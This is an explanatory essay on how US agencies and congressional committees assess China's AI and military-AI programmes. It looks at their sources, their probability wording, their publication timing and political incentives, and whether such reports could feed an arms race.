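# How governments assess rival AI programmes, and whether the assessments speed up an arms race

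## What an official assessment of a rival's AI is

An official assessment of a rival's AI is a government document that describes what another state can do with artificial intelligence, what it wants to do with it, or both. The best-documented ones are American and concern China. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* is a yearly public summary of threats from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The 2026 edition describes China as "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030."

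That sentence gives readers too little information to judge it. ODNI ranks China second by calling it the "most capable competitor", but doesn't say whether China trails by weeks or by years. It also doesn't say what China is second at. A country can be strong in one area and weak in another, whether that is designing models, making chips, spreading AI through an economy or equipping an army with it. The part about 2030 describes what China wants, and ODNI gives no source for it. The wording has also changed. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), ODNI wrote in the 2025 edition that China sought to become the "most influential AI power by 2030". The change may reflect new information or only an edit.

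The Pentagon's annual public report to Congress on China's military makes a more definite claim. In the 2025 edition, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (Department of War, 2025), officials wrote that Chinese companies and universities made progress on language models in 2024 that "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American ones. A performance gap can be measured, but the officials gave no figure for it, and the available figures differ. In spring 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its V4 model 3 to 6 months behind the best models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), which also reported other estimates of about seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) measured a gap of about eight months.

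The age of the information also matters. The Pentagon released its report quietly just before Christmas 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025), but the sentence about the gap describes 2024. The information was therefore about a year old, and a year is longer than any of these estimates of the gap.

### Four kinds of document

How much weight such a sentence can bear depends partly on the kind of document it comes from.

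An intelligence estimate is a government's considered judgement about a foreign capability or intention that it cannot observe directly. The classified version can draw on intercepted messages, satellite images and human agents. The president, senior officials, military commanders and some members of Congress read it. Outsiders see little of this material. In the foreword to the threat assessment, for instance, ODNI offers policymakers more "in a classified setting". Historians usually have to wait decades for classified estimates, so they can now check those from the Cold War in detail, but nobody outside government can check the current ones on Chinese AI.

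Congress also requires public reports by law. A 1999 statute requires the Pentagon's China report, which first appeared in 2000, and Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the threat assessment. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in October 2000 to report every year on the security side of trade with China and to recommend laws where it sees a need. All of these reports are formally written for Congress, but intelligence chiefs testified about the 2026 threat assessment before the Senate Intelligence Committee on the day of its release, with the press in the room, and anyone can download the text, including officials of the governments it describes. The reports come out every year whether or not the rival has done anything new, so their publication alone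 is not a sign of new danger.

Elected politicians sign congressional committee reports and write them to prompt action. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published one on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Over seven months the committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere, heard classified briefings and held closed-door meetings with agencies and researchers. The report has a foreword by the two chairmen, five groups of recommendations and a classified annex. It is meant for other legislators and for American companies, which it cautions against using the models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Because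 the report both presents evidence and recommends action, the recommendations may have influenced which evidence the committees chose to include.

A technical test doesn't require spying, because government engineers can run a Chinese model themselves once its developer has released it. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine sets of tasks in five fields, published its margins of error, and compared its findings with the developer's. CAISI found that, on the tests DeepSeek chose, the model looked level with American models about two months old, a more favourable result than DeepSeek claims in its own text. Engineers and company buyers can use such a test directly, and officials can cite it. Allies sometimes share the work. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American institutes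 tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Officials can present a test's results politically even when the method is sober. When NIST announced an earlier CAISI study of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates". A test also covers only the models that testers can access. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not released, so the real gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

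### Capability, intention and the word "could"

A capability is what a state can do, and an intention is what it has decided or would like to do. Analysts can photograph a missile or run a model, but for intentions they depend on speeches, plans and overheard conversations. Intentions can also change faster, since a leader can change course in an afternoon while a weapons programme takes years. ODNI's sentence about China combines a ranking of capability with a claim about intentions for 2030, so readers can easily give the claim about 2030 the confidence that the ranking deserves.

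Verbs are the best guide to which kind of judgement an analyst is making. In the same assessment, ODNI wrote that Iran had space rockets it "could use" to develop an intercontinental ballistic missile (a long-range missile able to carry a nuclear warhead) by 2035 "should Tehran decide to do so". This is a judgement about ability, and it leaves open whether Iran will decide to develop one. Elsewhere ODNI wrote that Chinese officials "probably fear" Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which is a judgement about likelihood. The sentence about AI contains neither "could" nor "probably".

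A worst-case estimate describes the most a rival could do, not what it will probably do. Military planners have good reason to ask for one, since being surprised can do them serious harm. But it misleads people who read it as a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new Chinese military system depends on getting enough advanced chips, then on training a good enough model, then on an army learning to use it, and that each step has an even chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The chance of the finished system is one in eight. An analyst can correctly write that China could have it, but a headline writer who drops the "could" is reporting a one-in-eight outcome as fact.

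That is one route to threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. A clearly labelled worst case is not inflation, but it is very hard to prove wrong. If Iran has no such missile in 2035, that will not show ODNI's sentence was wrong. Anyone scoring the accuracy of official estimates has to rely mostly on predictions of what will happen or how likely it is.

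### Why AI is harder to count than bombers or missiles

ODNI put the number of missiles that threaten the American homeland at more than 3,000, and projected more than 16,000 by 2035. The projection may turn out badly wrong, but missiles can be counted. The Pentagon's report ends with an appendix that sets out China's ground, naval, air and missile forces. No such inventory is possible for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the technology "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and they expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

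Chips are the easiest part of an AI programme to count. The Pentagon reported that DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-series processors. But chips are only an input to AI capability, and the same report describes Chinese efforts to get more performance out of weaker chips.

AI is hard to assess partly because software is easy to copy. A bomber is in one place at a time, whereas a model that a company has trained once can run on ten thousand machines or on none. The chairmen of the House committees made this point with a comparison to the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress eventually paid to remove in a $5 billion programme. An engineer can find a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because it can pass into other products under a new name. Copies and outputs also cross borders in both directions. *Chinese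 military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence. It is unclear whether an analyst should count the resulting systems as Chinese or American capability.

Civilian and military uses also overlap, and in China the overlap is government policy. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is trying to become a "world-class" military by 2049 and, according to the Pentagon, measures itself against the United States. A policy called military-civil fusion draws civilian companies and universities into the PLA's research and supply. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of the main body behind it in 2017. For AI, it works through research funds, state laboratories, conferences, industry associations and industrial parks.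 The Pentagon says these give the PLA an "opportunity" to put private breakthroughs into military systems, but that doesn't show that the PLA has adopted them. An analyst could defend counting every capable Chinese laboratory as a military asset or counting only known PLA contracts, and the first method would produce a far larger figure.

A demonstrated system also differs from a fielded one, which troops possess, maintain and have trained with. The PLA is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI is part of weapons, command and intelligence. The Pentagon judged that in 2024 the PLA was still working out the theory and doctrine for it. At that year's Zhuhai Airshow, Chinese firms exhibited drones, launchers and a model of a crewed fighter that would direct drone wingmen, all with advertised AI features. American analysts found these features either "aspirational" or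 modest. Most of the uncrewed systems still needed a person to program fixed targets, steer them remotely or supply a great deal of input. Judging Chinese military AI by the number of exhibits would therefore have overstated it, although countries also have systems they don't take to air shows, and leaving those out leads to understatement.

### How an assessment might feed an arms race

Such uncertainty worsens what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. ODNI has used the term about space, writing that improvements that make American satellites safer and more capable "will pose a security dilemma to U.S. competitors" and will probably push them towards new weapons. The Pentagon's China report provides another example. In the preface, officials wrote that "we do not seek to strangle, dominate,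 or humiliate China" and that they want to be too strong for anyone to consider aggression. Three pages later, they reported that Beijing believes both American parties are committed to containing China. A government can sometimes calm a rival by allowing its missiles to be counted, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has little military AI.

A published report threatens nobody by itself. It can contribute to a race only through what people do after reading it, and the feedback loop that critics fear has four links:

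1. Officials publish an assessment that overstates the rival, or reports it accurately.
2. Publication changes policy at home.
3. The rival notices.
4. The rival builds more than it would have built otherwise.

Officials then draw on the rival's new systems in their next assessment, and the cycle repeats unless one of the steps fails.

Each link needs its own evidence. An accurate assessment can start the loop just as an exaggerated one can, but accuracy determines whether the extra effort at home served a purpose. Accuracy can usually be judged only in hindsight, as with the missile gap, the Soviet lead in ICBMs that Americans feared around 1960 but that never existed. A budget increase after a report came out is not enough to show that the report changed policy at home. The president reads the classified estimates anyway, so publication has to affect policy through people who do not: voters,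 journalists, company managers, and the legislators who listen to them. Chinese statements or military writings that refer to the American reports would show that China noticed them.

The last link is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what China built with what it would have built if American officials had said nothing publicly. ODNI names a different cause, writing that the American lead in AI "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems". If American technology is the cause, China would be building much the same things even if American officials had published nothing about its AI.

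There are three competing views of what publishing these assessments does. The first is that it fuels a race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. On this view, all four links should hold. The second is that publication gives needed warning, because the rival builds in any case and silence would only leave one's own side unprepared. The House chairmen recall that a committee warned against Huawei's equipment in 2012 and that carriers went on buying it for years. On this view, assessments should prove broadly accurate and change policy at home, but not the rival's plans. The third is that domestic pressures drive both sides whatever anyone publishes, because companies want profits, armed services want budgets and leaders want growth. Spending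 in Washington and Beijing should then follow those pressures and not visibly change when a report appears.

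## Who writes the reports, by what rules, and with what incentives

The Pentagon's China report began as a way to win support for higher defence spending. Giselle Donnelly, who drafted the provision for it while on the House Armed Services Committee staff, gives the history in The Bulwark's *China’s Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*. She writes that House Republicans, frustrated by years of defence cuts, "copied the Reagan playbook". In 1981 the Reagan administration had started publishing *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated account of Soviet forces that Donnelly calls "enormously successful" as propaganda. The Clinton administration, which was steering China into the World Trade Organization, threatened to veto the defence bill. Donnelly thinks Congress might have given way but for Tillie Fowler, a Florida Republican.

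The provision became section 1202 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2000. The House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) had included a similar request. The first edition of the report, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Military Power of People's Republic of China* (2000), quotes the final wording. Congress asked for a forecast rather than a worst-case estimate, covering the "current and probable future course of military-technological development" in the PLA and probable Chinese strategy over the next 20 years.

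Congress keeps proposing changes to the reporting requirement. The House of Representatives' *H.R. 5180* (2025), a bill from September 2025, would extend the requirement, then due to end on 31 January 2027, to 2030 and add biotechnology and "emerging technologies" to its subjects. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend it to 2032, but that bill had not become law when the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) came out in July. *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), from the outside group With Honor, includes a proposal that the Pentagon also assess progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. If Congress agrees, officials will have to report on the subject every year, even if they know little about it.

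The law behind the Annual Threat Assessment is shorter and names no country. Codified in the U.S. Code's *National intelligence strategy* pages, it requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence and armed services committees a report on worldwide threats by the first Monday in February. The report must be unclassified and coordinated with the heads of the other agencies. The director may add a classified annex only to protect sources and methods, and must testify in public if the committees ask. The 2026 assessment came out in mid-March, about six weeks after the statutory date.

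### From collection to print

Analysts base the threat assessment's judgements on intercepted messages, satellite images, agents' reports and published material. The main drafters include the national intelligence officers, senior analysts at ODNI who each cover a region or a subject. Former officials told The Washington Times (2026) that the officer for China had drafted the 2026 section on China and Taiwan. Analysts at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and elsewhere then comment on the draft and argue over wording until the agencies all accept the text or record their disagreement.

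Senior officials decide how to arrange the findings. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the 2026 assessment followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy, beginning with threats to the homeland (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). Migration and drug trafficking therefore came well before China. She added that the judgements were those of the intelligence agencies and not her own. But an anonymous defender of the China officer, cited by The Washington Times, said that top officials largely drive the process and choose analysts with that in mind. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because the drafts are secret.

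The China report is produced differently. The Pentagon's policy office, which also manages American defence policy towards China, plays a central part. At the launch of the 2024 edition, recorded in CSIS's *A Discussion on the Defense Department’s 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024), Deputy Assistant Secretary Michael Chase described how "we" refine the estimates every year. Other departments and agencies review the text, according to Aviation Defence Universe's *DoD releases 2019 report on military and security developments in China* (2019). The National Interest's *The Pentagon Reports* calls the product a "bureaucratically assembled patchwork of information".

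This arrangement gives the same officials two reasons to slant the assessment. A growing threat justifies their strategy, while Chinese weaknesses suggest that the strategy is working. Assistant Secretary Ely Ratner raised both themes at the 2024 launch. He called China the only country with both the will and, increasingly, the capability to change the international order. He also praised the administration's defence budgets as the "most strategy-driven" in the department's history and said the United States was "absolutely keeping pace". None of this proves that anyone altered a finding. The 2024 edition raised the estimate of Chinese nuclear warheads from 500 to 600 and added a section on corruption in the PLA, so readers could find support for either theme.

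Officials also choose how much attention to seek. They held that public event and issued a fact sheet for the 2024 edition. *U.S. Department of Defense/War Annual Reports to Congress on China’s Military Power* (Erickson, 2025), an archive of all the editions, lists no fact sheet for 2025.

### The rules on probability and sources

American intelligence analysts work under written standards that grew out of two failures. According to the National Intelligence University, the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2002 estimate that overstated the threat from Iraq's weapons led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring checks on analysts' work.

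The main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts must be objective, keep their judgements free of "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint", deliver them in time to be useful, and draw on all available information. They must also separate facts from assumptions, consider other explanations and say when a judgement has changed. If two agencies disagree significantly, readers should hear about it. Analysts must not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

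For likelihood, the directive ties words to percentages and offers two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

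On this scale, ODNI's statement that Chinese officials "probably fear" the Golden Dome missile shield leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that they don't. Many readers would take "probably" to mean something more certain. The scale does not include "could" or "may".

An analyst's confidence in a judgement is separate from the likelihood of the event, and depends on the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst might think it likely that a Chinese laboratory has trained a certain model, but have low confidence because the claim rests on one informant. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. However, it does not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies use them inconsistently, so "moderate confidence" may mean different things in different agencies'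 reports.

A companion directive, number 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add numbered endnotes wherever a judgement depends on a source, and to describe the source's age, access, and possible bias or deception. It also encourages them to summarise the strengths and weaknesses of all the sources together. Each endnote should point to the most original source available. This protects against circular reporting, in which several sources repeat one original claim until it looks independently confirmed.

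The public sees almost none of this sourcing. Directive 206 says that when analysts intend a product for release, "sourcing information will be removed prior to publication". The removal protects intelligence sources, since an endnote could expose an agent or a tapped cable, but it also prevents readers from telling a claim with five independent sources from a claim with one.

Gabbard did keep the probability words "likely" and "probably" throughout her statement presenting the 2026 assessment, though she gave no confidence levels and mentioned no disagreement between agencies. The Department of War's 2025 China report uses such words too. Its first chapter says that a shared interest in countering the United States "almost certainly" drives China's partnership with Russia, that mutual distrust "likely" limits it, and that China "probably" holds exercises abroad to make its presence there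 seem normal. These words come from both of the sets of terms in Directive 203, which strongly discourages mixing them and requires a disclaimer from analysts who do. The chapter's discussion of Russia has no disclaimer. This may break no rule, because the directive binds intelligence agencies and not the Pentagon's policy office, but it means readers can't safely assume that "probably" in the China report stands for 55 to 80 percent.

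The estimates of Chinese defence spending show why the rule on explaining changes exists. At the 2024 launch, the moderator noted that the Pentagon had estimated true spending at 30 to 40 percent above China's published budget in 2023, and 40 to 90 percent above it in 2024. Chase replied that officials adjust their methods and add new data each year, but he did not say which had changed the estimate. The 2025 edition gave a range of 32 to 63 percent. A reader who saw only the 2024 figure might conclude that China was hiding far more money than before, though the increase may have come from a change in the Pentagon's methods.

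In Britain, the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office agree on a single text in the Joint Intelligence Committee. American agencies usually settle an estimate among themselves and can print a dissent. The British method makes policy officials less likely to ignore a judgement they helped approve, but it can hide disagreement and involves them more closely in the drafting. British analysts also have a probability scale with deliberate gaps between its bands, so "likely" covers 55 to 75 percent and "highly likely" starts at 80. Most of the committee's papers stay secret, and Britain has no counterpart to the Pentagon's yearly China report. In 2002 the British government published an intelligence-based dossier on Iraq's weapons that left out warnings about how thin the evidence was, an omission criticised in 2004 by an official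 review led by Lord Butler. The CIA's public paper on Iraq, published ten days after the dossier, also dropped caveats and dissents from the secret estimate.

### Why the China report is a year old

The report grew from 23 pages in its first edition to 182 in the 2024 edition. Officials stop adding most information months before release, and the departments then review the draft. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College considers some lag unavoidable in a government document prepared this way, but says the Pentagon's record-late publication in 2025 probably made the lag worse.

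The delay has grown in recent years. The 2023 edition came out on 19 October and covered events to the end of 2022, according to a passage quoted in *U.S. Department of Defense Annual Reports to Congress on China’s Military Power* (Erickson, 2024). The 2025 edition came out on 23 December, and many of its facts go no further than late 2024 or early 2025. Those facts will be about a year older when the next edition replaces them. This may be tolerable for shipyards and missile silos, but it means that the Pentagon's current public account can describe AI models that Chinese developers have since replaced several times.

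Chris Estep worked on the Pentagon's Indo-Pacific policy team until January 2025. In *Make the Pentagon's China Report Really Matter* (2025), he proposes keeping the annual report but adding regular updates through the year, prepared with the help of AI tools and published sources.

### Who gains from alarm

Estep also wants the Pentagon to release the China report in spring, with its budget request. In recent years the two have often come out more than six months apart. He says the report should not recommend how much to spend, but that Congress should be able to compare the threats with the budget and make sure the budget meets them. A joint release would make that easier, but the officials drafting the report would know that every finding would become an argument for or against a budget line in the week of publication.

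The report comes out at a poor time for anyone who wants it to raise spending. Since the late 1970s, Congress has enacted its defence authorization acts an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, in mid-November, according to the Congressional Research Service. The last two editions of the report came out later than that, in the second half of December.

Chinese state media have made two conflicting points about the Pentagon's 2025 report. In China Daily, Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao (2025) wrote that the Pentagon produced it for Congress and that its real purpose was "not truth — but money". Liang (2026), in *The season for speculation*, pointed out in Beijing Review that the Senate had already passed the year's defence bill on 17 December, six days before the report's release. This timing weakens the claim about money but does not refute it, because Congress provides the money through separate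 appropriation bills, and the report could also influence later budgets.

Donnelly's account is the best evidence that legislators wanted the China report for its effect on spending. She is describing her own work, and she approves of it. But her account covers only what the law's sponsors wanted in 1999. The people who have written the report since then work for a different branch of government and have served presidents of both parties.

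Intelligence agencies have their own incentive to lean towards warning, since people blame them more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. If M is the blame for a missed threat and F is the blame for a false alarm, an agency that wants to minimise its expected blame should warn whenever the probability of the threat is above F/(F + M). If a missed threat brings nine times as much blame as a false alarm, that threshold is one in ten, which Directive 203 calls "very unlikely". A warning at that probability can be honest, but it becomes misleading if the probability is left out before it reaches the reader.

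The response to the 2026 threat assessment is an example of this blame. ODNI judged that Beijing did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. The Washington Times then published an article in which nearly all the experts quoted faulted the assessment for understating the threat. One retired Navy captain called it "blatantly wrong", and another recalled that Americans had misjudged Japan before Pearl Harbor. The newspaper named the officer who had drafted the passage and reported that he had donated $500 to Kamala Harris in 2024. One newspaper's choice of experts is weak evidence of wider opinion, but an analyst who read the article would have learned that a reassuring judgement can bring personal attacks. False alarms can have consequences too, as the 2004 law shows, but in that case the United States had gone to war first.

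The critics also confused capability with intention. The retired captain called the judgement wrong on the grounds that two Chinese leaders had ordered the PLA to build forces able to take Taiwan. But an order to be ready by a certain date is not a plan to attack then. The Pentagon's statement that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by late 2027 is therefore compatible with ODNI's judgement.

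Companies also have an interest in the assessments. Defence contractors sell weapons to counter threats, and American AI companies can see things that agencies may not, such as attempts to copy their models. In policy proposals sent to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state and asked for relief from US state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Its warning may be correct, but OpenAI stood to gain from it. Other firms have the opposite interest. Airbnb and DoorDash, which gave documents to the House committees investigating Chinese models, buy AI and would lose a cheap supplier if Congress restricted those models. None of this shows that a company's evidence has distorted the Pentagon's report or ODNI's, but outsiders would struggle to detect such distortion because officials remove the sources before publication.

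### Pressure to reassure

Donnelly is candid about the China report's origins, but she thinks it has avoided the hyperbole of its Soviet predecessor. She regards this as an analytical strength and a possible political weakness, and says Fowler would be "steaming mad" that the report has not produced a military build-up on Reagan's scale. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reacted similarly to the 2010 edition. It found plenty of alarming information but said the report left "the obvious strategic conclusions" to the reader. People who want more defence spending have no reason to invent restraint in a document that could help them, so their comments are good evidence of its tone.

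The spending figures also suggest that the Pentagon office isn't choosing the most frightening numbers available. Donnelly cites an estimate by Mackenzie Eaglen, her colleague at the American Enterprise Institute, that China spent $711 billion on defence in 2022. The top of the Pentagon's range was much lower, at $450 billion in the 2024 edition and $377 billion in the 2025 edition. The report's moderate tone and figures could still be wrong.

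In the preface to the 2025 edition, administration officials reassured readers that relations with China were "stronger than they have been in many years". They promised more contact between the two armed forces and described American interests in the region as "scoped and reasonable". In earlier editions, officials had called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon plans its forces. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’* connects the new tone with President Trump's wider security strategy. The China Daily writers said that the report "speaks with two voices". On the page after the preface, the executive summary states that China's "historic military buildup has made the U.S. homeland increasingly vulnerable".

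The most likely explanation is that the preface states the administration's policy, while the summary describes the PLA. Political appointees who wanted to soften the findings to match the policy would probably have cut that sentence from the summary. They may have softened others, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the drafts. Erickson, who has followed every edition, found no weakening of the main military judgements and thought this edition's explanation of Xi Jinping's 2027 goal was the clearest so far.

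Critics suspected something similar of the threat assessment. The Washington Times raised the possibility that analysts had softened the passage on Taiwan before a visit by Trump to China, but offered no evidence. John Tkacik, a former State Department analyst and one of the critics the newspaper quoted, thought the main conclusion was probably right but the reasoning was too simple. A senior intelligence official replied that the passage matched other assessments from across the agencies. Some of the China officer's colleagues said that people inside ODNI had opposed him for being too hawkish.

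Events in 2025 had made these suspicions easier to hold. In May of that year Gabbard dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, Michael Collins, and his deputy. The council, where the national intelligence officers work, had just contradicted the administration by finding that Venezuela's government probably did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua. Gabbard's office said she was removing politics from intelligence. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the head of the DIA, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Two months earlier, the DIA had suggested in a preliminary report that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months, while the President was saying they had destroyed it.

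Neither case concerned China or AI. The council's unwelcome judgement was that a threat was smaller than the White House said, and the DIA's was that one was more durable. If analysts drew a lesson, it would be to avoid contradicting the President, who may want alarming assessments of one country and reassuring ones of another, depending on his policy towards each. In 2026 Trump was seeking better relations with Beijing, so an analyst worried about keeping a job would have had reason to play down China's military plans, which is the opposite of what the theory of threat inflation predicts.

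Directive 203 gives analysts some protection through ODNI's ombuds, a senior official to whom they can complain in confidence about political pressure or bias. Analysts from other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The ombuds can hold no other post at ODNI, and can advise analysts and start inquiries, but the directive gives the ombuds no power to stop a director from dismissing someone. In December 2025 the U.S. Congress (2025) used the annual defence act to introduce a yearly survey of intelligence employees about analytic objectivity and to require yearly training in the analytic standards, with a report on the training.

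## What American reports say about Chinese military AI, and on what sources

The Pentagon's 2025 China report describes Chinese AI in three different ways. The executive summary says China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI. A later chapter describes the AI features shown at Zhuhai in 2024 as aspirational or modest, and the next chapter says Chinese language models have narrowed the gap with American ones.

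These statements are compatible because the narrowing gap is in software from companies and universities, while the verdict on Zhuhai is about weapons and their makers' claims about them. A language model can write code well without helping a drone to find its own target. Officials said language models could help the PLA by writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions, and tailoring synthetic content for influence campaigns. People do all of this work at desks, so progress in it would not have been visible at Zhuhai.

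Officials left their reservations out of the executive summary. The judgement on Zhuhai comes 56 pages after the summary, and on the next page they wrote that China's AI sector in 2024 still had too little access to accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models.

The headlines also came from the front of the report. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) led with the summary's sentence about a "historic" build-up. Officials had supported that sentence by citing China's nuclear, naval, long-range strike, cyber and space forces, but not AI. The Washington Examiner led with the softer language of the preface. The headlines were not wrong, but neither was about Chinese AI.

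The report's most definite claim that anyone in China has used AI against a real target is about hacking. It says that by 2024, hackers linked to the Chinese state had used AI to "inform network reconnaissance, support social engineering, and refine operational commands." *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2024) had used nearly the same terms, including "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and "LLM-supported social engineering", to describe state-linked hackers whom Microsoft and OpenAI had caught using OpenAI's models. The Pentagon probably took its example from there. The evidence is good, since OpenAI could see what its users typed, but a reader of the China report would assume that the government had found the evidence itself.

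### What changed from one report to the next

The Pentagon had apparently not published a 2026 edition by 5 December 2026, so the 2025 edition remains its latest public account. In the 2022 edition, officials said the PLA planned for what it called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, in which a network using AI and big data would find weak points in American forces for the PLA to strike. Most of the detail about AI in the 2025 edition concerns commercial models and chips, which outsiders can check more easily than plans.

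ODNI reworded its sentence about 2030 in the Annual Threat Assessment and also dropped a probability. In 2025 it wrote that China "almost certainly" (95 to 99 percent on the official scale) had a national strategy to displace the United States, but in 2026 it gave no likelihood. Analysts may have come to regard the aim as a fact. They would have some grounds for this, because China's government published an AI plan in 2017 with targets for 2025 and 2030, including becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is public, but whether it amounts to a plan to *displace* the United States is a matter of interpretation, and a probability word would have reminded readers of this.

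ODNI judged in 2025 that the PLA "probably plans" to use language models to spread fake news and imitate people online. Later that year the Pentagon wrote that such models "are useful for" influence operations. The Pentagon's statement is about what the models can be used for, so it does not confirm ODNI's judgment about what the PLA intends.

Congressional estimates of the American lead have changed in an odd way. In April 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, it opened by saying that the lead was probably closer to three months, not the "often-cited 18 months". In November 2026 the same committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security warned that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind". The six-month estimate they were correcting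 was twice the one the select committee had given 19 months earlier, and the chairmen do not explain in their foreword how the two fit together. If both were right when written, China had not gained ground overall.

The chairmen limited the later claim to "critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity", and they had specific evidence for that narrower claim. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber attacks on its own. The developer rated the model as comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

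The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report on 18 November, two days before the House committees. Two of its ten chapters deal with China's technology ambitions, one covering data, which the commissioners say China is turning into "assets and ammunition", and the other covering China's bid to control the "AI stack", meaning everything from chips to finished models. The House Select Committee on China had used the same idea in April 2026, writing in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications". Both bodies treat industrial independence as the threat, which is a much broader concern than the drones and decision aids in the Pentagon's report. On that view, ordinary investment in Chinese chip factories counts as evidence of danger.

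### What each kind of source can prove

Almost all of these claims rest on a few types of evidence.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PLA journals | What officers and scholars are thinking | Whether commanders agree or anyone has built it |
| Purchase notices | What a unit wanted, and when | Whether it got it |
| Contract awards | Which supplier won | Delivery, quality and use |
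| Papers and patents | That researchers tried a method | Whether it works outside the laboratory |
| Air shows | What makers hope to sell | Whether the features work, and what stays hidden |
| Company claims | What a firm has seen or wants buyers to believe | Whatever the firm prefers to leave out |
| Chip counts | A rough limit on computing power | What the owner does with it |
| Classified collection | Potentially any of the above | The public cannot check it |

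The House joint report contains some of the most specific public evidence on purchases, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the records. In October 2024 a PLA buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network. In January 2026 the military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support work with both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A project in May listed four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models) and required them to run on an internal network with no internet connection. A notice on 2 July called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records, and another on 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise attacking and defending computers, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

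These notices go further than the Pentagon's statement that military-civil fusion gives the PLA an "opportunity" to use private breakthroughs. They show military buyers asking for particular commercial models by name, for uses ranging from paperwork to training for cyber attacks. But the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek's models. The notices also do not show that the company has helped the PLA, because a buyer can run an open-weight model without contacting its developer. Airbnb, for example, told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

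Some PLA tenders never lead to a purchase, and outsiders often can't tell which. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it, according to its article in the Taipei Times (2025). State media had already shown armed robot dogs from the company Unitree in Chinese military drills, so the PLA has robot dogs, but it is unknown whether any of them meet the tender's requirements.

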